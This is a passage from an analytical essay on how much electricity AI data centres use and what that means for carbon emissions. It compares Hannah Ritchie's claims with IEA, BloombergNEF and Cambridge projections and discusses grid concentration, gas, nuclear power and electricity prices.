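| 12% | 855 TWh | 1,506 TWh |
| 17% | 1,063 TWh | 2,331 TWh |

Both rates come from recent experience, yet the forecasts are 208 TWh apart after five years and 825 TWh apart after ten.

In her July 2026 article for Our World in Data, Ritchie writes that data centres make up a relatively small share of the world's electricity and "that won't change in the coming years". This is surprisingly firm for a section whose heading calls future demand "very uncertain". In the same article, she gives the IEA's projection that the share will double, from 1.5% to 3% by 2030.

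The two statements are compatible if she means that the share will stay small, rather than that it will stay the same. How long that holds depends on the forecast. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, Siddharth Singh, who co-leads the IEA's work on AI, says that world electricity use grew by 3% in 2025. If it keeps growing at that rate from 28,600 TWh, the shares work out as follows:

| Forecast | 2030 | 2035 |
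|---|---|---|
| IEA headwinds case | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| IEA base case | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| IEA lift-off case | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| BloombergNEF | | 6.1% |

People may disagree about whether 6% is small, but it is four times today's share. To reach 10% by 2030, data centres' electricity use would have to grow by about 47% a year, which shortages of chips and power make very unlikely. Reaching 10% by 2035 would take growth of about 23% a year for ten years, which is faster than any forecast in the table but not far above the 17% growth in 2025. Ritchie's claim is very likely to hold until 2030 and is reasonable for a few years after that, but for 2035 it depends on the kind of long-range projection she tells readers to distrust.

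### What training compute would reveal

In *AI leaders say they want transparency* (December 2026), Ritchie and her Our World in Data colleagues Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler argue that AI companies should have to publish their training compute, the number of calculations used to train each model. These figures might narrow the uncertainty in forecasts. The companies already have them, so they wouldn't need to build a new reporting system.

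Outsiders rely mostly on Epoch AI's indirect estimates, which can be off by a factor of 30 or more. Voluntary disclosure seems unlikely to fix this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades companies on what they publish, lists training compute among the topics they are most secretive about.

Ritchie and her colleagues want the figures because AI has improved for two reasons that are hard to separate. Companies have used far more compute, and researchers have found better ways to design and train models, which the three call "know-how". They compare this with the Industrial Revolution, when output could grow through longer working hours or better machines. Growth from longer hours was limited because there are only 24 hours in a day.

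If AI's progress has come mostly from compute, further progress needs ever more chips, data centres and electricity. Shortages of these could then slow AI down, and Ritchie and her colleagues think some of the more dramatic growth scenarios would look less likely. If progress has come mostly from know-how, AI could keep improving quickly even while construction lags.

If AI progress depends on compute, companies have a reason to build as much as they can, which pushes electricity demand up until they reach the limits. If progress comes from know-how, they can get the same result with less electricity, but better and cheaper models may attract so many more users that total demand still rises. Training also seems to account for only a small part of today's demand. Published training figures would help forecasters judge how much computing power companies need to keep improving their models,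 but to project electricity use, forecasters would also need to know how much people use those models.

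## What the figures meant for decarbonisation

Decarbonisation means cutting the carbon dioxide that the energy system emits, mainly by replacing fossil fuels. In October 2025 the magazine Yale Environment 360 asked Ritchie whether AI's electricity demand would be a lifeline for fossil power. She answered, "Potentially in the short term," in an interview that Mother Jones republished as *This Data Scientist Sees Progress in the Climate Change Fight*. But based on the projections, she didn't see AI as "a dramatically different challenge" from the rest of electrification.

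She had been slow to write about AI in her books too. The first draft of *Clearing the Air* (2025), which answers 50 questions about climate solutions, left it out because there was almost no data. She added a question on AI before publication. In October 2025 she told Ben Yeoh, in a podcast episode also called *Clearing the Air*, that she might now write it differently because the subject moves so fast.

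### Data centres beside other growth

Ritchie's main argument in the interview was that data centres would add less demand by 2030 than air conditioning, electric vehicles or industry. This matches the IEA's 2025 projections, which Gabbatiss sets out in *AI* (2025), an article for the climate website Carbon Brief:

| Source of demand | Growth from 2024 to 2030 |
|---|---|
| Industry | 1,936 TWh |
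| Electric vehicles | 838 TWh |
| Air conditioning | 651 TWh |
| Data centres, base case | 530 TWh |

Data centres account for 8% of all growth in electricity demand in the base case. In the original lift-off case their share is 12%, or about 830 TWh, which puts them above air conditioning and almost level with electric vehicles. The IEA has since cut that case, and its latest projection implies growth of about 585 TWh from 2024, so Ritchie's ranking still holds if the projections for the other uses haven't changed much. In her 2026 newsletter article, Ritchie put data centres' share of growth over the next five years at 9%.

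This comparison is a good guide to how much electricity the world will have to generate, but a worse guide to emissions. Electric cars turn about 80% of their electricity into motion, while the petrol cars they replace turn only about 20% of their fuel into motion. On those figures, 838 TWh of charging would replace about 3,350 TWh of petrol. This is why Ritchie, in *How unprecedented is power demand growth in the United States?*, called rising electricity demand "often a good thing". Data centres, like air conditioning, mostly add demand without replacing any fuel.

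Data centres do have the advantage of already running on electricity, so they become cleaner whenever the grid does, without needing new technology of their own. Ritchie told Yeoh that the world already has cheap, proven ways to decarbonise electricity, while solutions for industries such as cement are at a much earlier stage.

The United States has also handled fast growth in electricity generation before. The consultancy McKinsey projects that American generation, which has been nearly flat since 2005, will grow by 3.5% a year to 2040. Ritchie found that it grew by more than 5% in most years of the 1950s and 1960s, and by 3% to 4% in most years of the two decades after that. But at 3.5% a year, the country would have to add 150 to 250 TWh every year in the 2030s, which it has never done for long. Ritchie concluded that it would need to build a lot of new capacity quickly.

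### A few grids carry most of the load

Data centres could account for as much as half of the growth in American electricity demand over the next five years. Ritchie says this is because companies are building most of the new data centres in the United States and other demand there is growing slowly. The country has no boom in electric vehicles, almost everyone already has air conditioning, and it isn't adding much heavy industry.

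Within countries, the demand is concentrated further:

- Ireland's data centres use more than 20% of its electricity, up from the 17% that Ritchie gave in 2024.
- In Dublin the share is 79%, according to an estimate by the Oeko-Institute that Gabbatiss cites.
- Virginia's data centres use more than a quarter of the state's electricity.
- Nearly half of American data-centre capacity is in five regional clusters.

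Ritchie calls this concentration the key challenge. In her newsletter she wrote that a handful of places would also struggle to power all the world's kettles or washing machines. A global share of only 1.5% doesn't make it easier for a grid operator in Virginia to meet local demand, because the operator can't use spare power from another continent and may not have the lines to bring it from another state.

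Geographic concentration also affects emissions, because a data centre mostly uses whatever mix of power its local grid provides. If companies cluster their data centres where that mix is carbon-intensive, a low global total for electricity use will not show that emissions per unit of electricity are high.

### Why fast building favours gas

The other difficulty Ritchie raises is that companies can build data centres faster than anyone can supply them with power. Wind and solar farms are quick to build, but they too have to wait for a grid connection. Ritchie said in Cleaning Up's *Less Doom, More Data* (2025) that most people working in clean energy would name grid queues as their biggest barrier. Britain, for example, long served projects in the order they applied, so a developer with no serious plans could hold up one who was ready to build. It is now moving the most advanced projects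 to the front of the queue.

When demand rises before new plants are ready, existing ones have to produce more. Wind and solar farms already generate whenever the weather allows, and nuclear plants usually run close to full power, so the spare capacity is mostly in gas and coal plants. Ritchie said in the Yale interview that "you just go for what is available", which is often a gas plant running below full capacity.

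Developers who build their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection burn still more gas. Gabbatiss reports that the research group Global Energy Monitor counted about 38 GW of such plants in development for data centres, but warned that rising costs and long waits for equipment could stop many of them. Planned American gas capacity nonetheless tripled in 2025, with much of it meant for AI, according to the group's findings reported in Briefly's *US leads record global surge in gas-fired power driven by AI demands*.

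Many technology companies would rather use nuclear power, which is low-carbon and runs day and night. Microsoft has agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reopened reactor at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where another reactor partly melted down in 1979. Ritchie used this deal in 2024 to show how a number can be large for a company and small for a country. In its prime the reactor produced about 7.2 TWh a year:

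- 7.2 ÷ 4,250 = about 0.2% of American generation
- 7.2 ÷ 29,500 = about 0.02% of world generation

That would run eight 100 MW data centres at full power all year. So Microsoft could need an entire nuclear plant without noticeably changing national demand.

But electricity demand from the world's data centres grew by about 70 TWh in 2025, nearly ten times the reactor's annual output. In the IEA's base case, it grows by an average of 92 TWh a year until 2030. Nuclear power could cover that growth only if about 13 such reactors opened every year just for data centres.

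Reopening a reactor is much quicker than building one, but few closed reactors are in good enough condition. Ritchie's concerns about nuclear power are cost and time. She doesn't think safety rules it out, since air pollution from fossil fuels kills millions of people a year. She told Cleaning Up that China and South Korea build plants in five or six years, but she was pessimistic about the United States and Europe matching them. New nuclear plants there will therefore do little to replace gas before 2030.

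### Where the electricity comes from

In her July 2026 article for Our World in Data, Ritchie wrote that for the climate, how data centres' electricity is generated "arguably matters more than how much it uses". Emissions depend on both:

*emissions = electricity generated × CO2 per unit of electricity*

According to the IEA's *Energy supply for AI*, a chapter of its 2025 report, coal supplies about 30% of data centres' electricity worldwide, renewables 27%, gas 26% and nuclear 15%. These shares describe the power that data centres physically use, whatever clean-energy contracts their owners have signed. They vary widely between regions, as do the IEA's November 2026 projections, which Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*:

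| Region | Around 2024 | 2030, World Energy Outlook 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Gas over 40%, coal about 15% | Gas about 60% |
| China | Coal nearly 70% | Coal nearly half, at AI data centres |
| European Union | | Renewables about 70% |

The American projection seems to have shifted towards gas. In 2025 the IEA expected gas to add a little over 130 TWh to American data centres' supply by 2030 and renewables to add 110 TWh. That would have given gas about half of the total, well below the 60 per cent in the newer projection.

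Even the current electricity mix of American data centres may be dirtier than the IEA estimates. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe writes in *When AI hurts the climate—and when it helps* that their electricity is nearly 50% more carbon-intensive than the grid's. The IEA's mix for them is close to the national average, so the two sources must assign power plants to data centres differently.

For the world as a whole, the IEA's 2025 base case has data centres' emissions peaking at around 320 million tonnes of CO2 in 2030 and falling to around 300 million in 2035. The amount of electricity keeps rising, so each unit must get cleaner:

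- 2030: 320 million tonnes ÷ 1,000 TWh = 0.32 kg per kilowatt-hour
- 2035: 300 million tonnes ÷ 1,300 TWh = 0.23 kg per kilowatt-hour

These totals are for generation, so they are higher than the IEA's consumption figures. Data centres' share of the world's CO2 emissions rises from about 0.5% in 2024 to about 1% in 2030, or 1.4% if AI grows faster. These shares are small, but Gabbatiss points out that data centres are one of the few sectors whose emissions the IEA expects to grow.

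The World Energy Outlook of November 2026 projects that emissions will rise by 70% by 2030 while electricity use doubles. Emissions per unit of electricity would therefore fall by only about 15%. Singh, of the IEA, gave The Innovator an estimate that emissions will double by 2030, which would mean almost no improvement. Neither projection supports the idea that cleaner grids will cancel out the growth this decade.

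Ritchie's claim that the source of electricity matters more than the amount is convincing for comparisons between places. A data centre in eastern China gets nearly 70% of its power from coal, while the IEA expects renewables and nuclear to supply 85% of European data centres' electricity by 2030. The claim is less convincing for comparisons between the IEA's scenarios. Fossil fuels supply around 40% of the electricity in 2035 in all four of its 2025 cases, so emissions depend mostly on how much electricity data centres use. In the lift-off case, generation in 2035 is 45% higher than in the base case, and emissions peak at nearly 1.5 times the base-case maximum.

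The amount by which demand grows also affects how the electricity is generated. Between 2024 and 2030, fossil fuels provide over 40% of the additional electricity in the base case but nearly 50% in the lift-off case, because clean power can't expand fast enough to meet the extra demand.

### The case that AI threatens climate goals

In a much more alarming projection, researchers at the University of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy expect data centres to produce 8% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions by 2040. They start from a current share of nearly 1.5% and assume it grows by 15% to 30% a year. They combined forecasts from consultancies and acknowledge that these rest on claims by technology companies, which have an interest in making AI's future look big.

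The published numbers are hard to reconcile. Even the lowest growth rate leads to more than 8% after 15 years:

- 1.5% × 1.15^15 = 12.2%
- growth needed to go from 1.5% to 8% in 15 years = 11.8% a year

The 8% fits better with the researchers' most conservative estimate, in which the industry's energy use grows fivefold, since five times 1.5% is 7.5%. But this assumes that emissions grow as fast as energy use, with little or no progress in cleaning up the grid.

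The starting share matters even more. The IEA puts data centres at 0.5% of CO2 emissions, a third of the Cambridge figure, and their share of all greenhouse gases would be lower still. Starting from 0.5%, the same growth leads to about 2.7% in 2040. Ritchie's scepticism about projections more than ten years ahead applies to this figure too, but also to the decline the IEA projects after 2030. That decline depends partly on small modular reactors, a new type of nuclear plant that the IEA expects to start supplying data centres after 2030.

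National projections can be worrying even over shorter periods. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, estimated in January 2026 that data centres would raise CO2 emissions from American power plants by 19% to 29% over ten years if policies stayed the same. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI is pushing us towards a carbon emissions climate disaster* (2026) describes the analysis, which also found that a few simple policies could bring emissions back down. The findings are compatible with a global share of around 1%, and they support Ritchie's emphasis on how countries generate their power. But they also show that an increase that is small globally can be a serious setback for one of the largest emitters.

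Critics also argue that new demand keeps old fossil plants running. Suppose a region builds wind farms that generate 10 TWh a year. Without new demand, its gas plants could generate 10 TWh less. If new data centres use that much electricity, the gas plants generate as much as before. Gas plants emit roughly 0.4 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, so the region emits about 4 million tonnes a year more than it would without the data centres, even if their owners have contracts for all the wind power.

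The argument assumes that someone would have built the wind farms anyway. If technology companies paid for wind farms that nobody else would have built, their data centres can cause little extra CO2. Some of their contracts probably do this. But the IEA attributes most of the cleaner supply to the general expansion of renewables, which would otherwise have displaced more coal and gas. Its finding that renewables meet nearly half of the new demand therefore makes data centres' effect on emissions look smaller than it is.

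Some past evidence supports the critics' view. The economist Gino Gancia reports that between 2002 and 2022, local growth in AI in the United States raised emissions and shifted power generation from renewable to non-renewable sources. For most of that period, before the current boom, data centres were smaller and there was less wind and solar power to build, so the size of the effect may be different now.

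In the Yale interview, Ritchie concedes much of this for the short term. She also said there that she doesn't care how many coal plants China builds, only how much coal it burns, which is a useful standard for AI in the longer term. By that standard, a new gas plant does little harm if it later stands idle as a backup, but running an old gas plant for more hours does harm straight away, even if nobody builds anything new. Her position doesn't explain what would make companies stop using these plants once cleaner power is available. A gas plant can last for decades, and an owner who has paid for one has good reason to keep running it.

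AI might also cut emissions elsewhere, for example by helping factories and power grids waste less energy. In an exploratory analysis, the IEA found that such savings could cancel out the extra emissions from data centres. But it added that AI adoption was not on course to achieve those savings.

Data centres could also slow decarbonisation by making electricity scarcer or more expensive for everyone else. The IEA warns that meeting their demand could hold back electrification if countries don't invest enough in their grids. Campaign groups say in a statement published by the American privacy organisation EPIC that electric heating and transport should take priority over AI when power is short. Higher prices could slow decarbonisation well before there is a shortage. *The effects of load growth on electricity prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University, concludes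 that without better coordination, the mismatch in building times could shift costs to consumers. A household that pays more for electricity has less reason to give up its petrol car or gas boiler, and the emissions from either wouldn't appear in any estimate for data centres.
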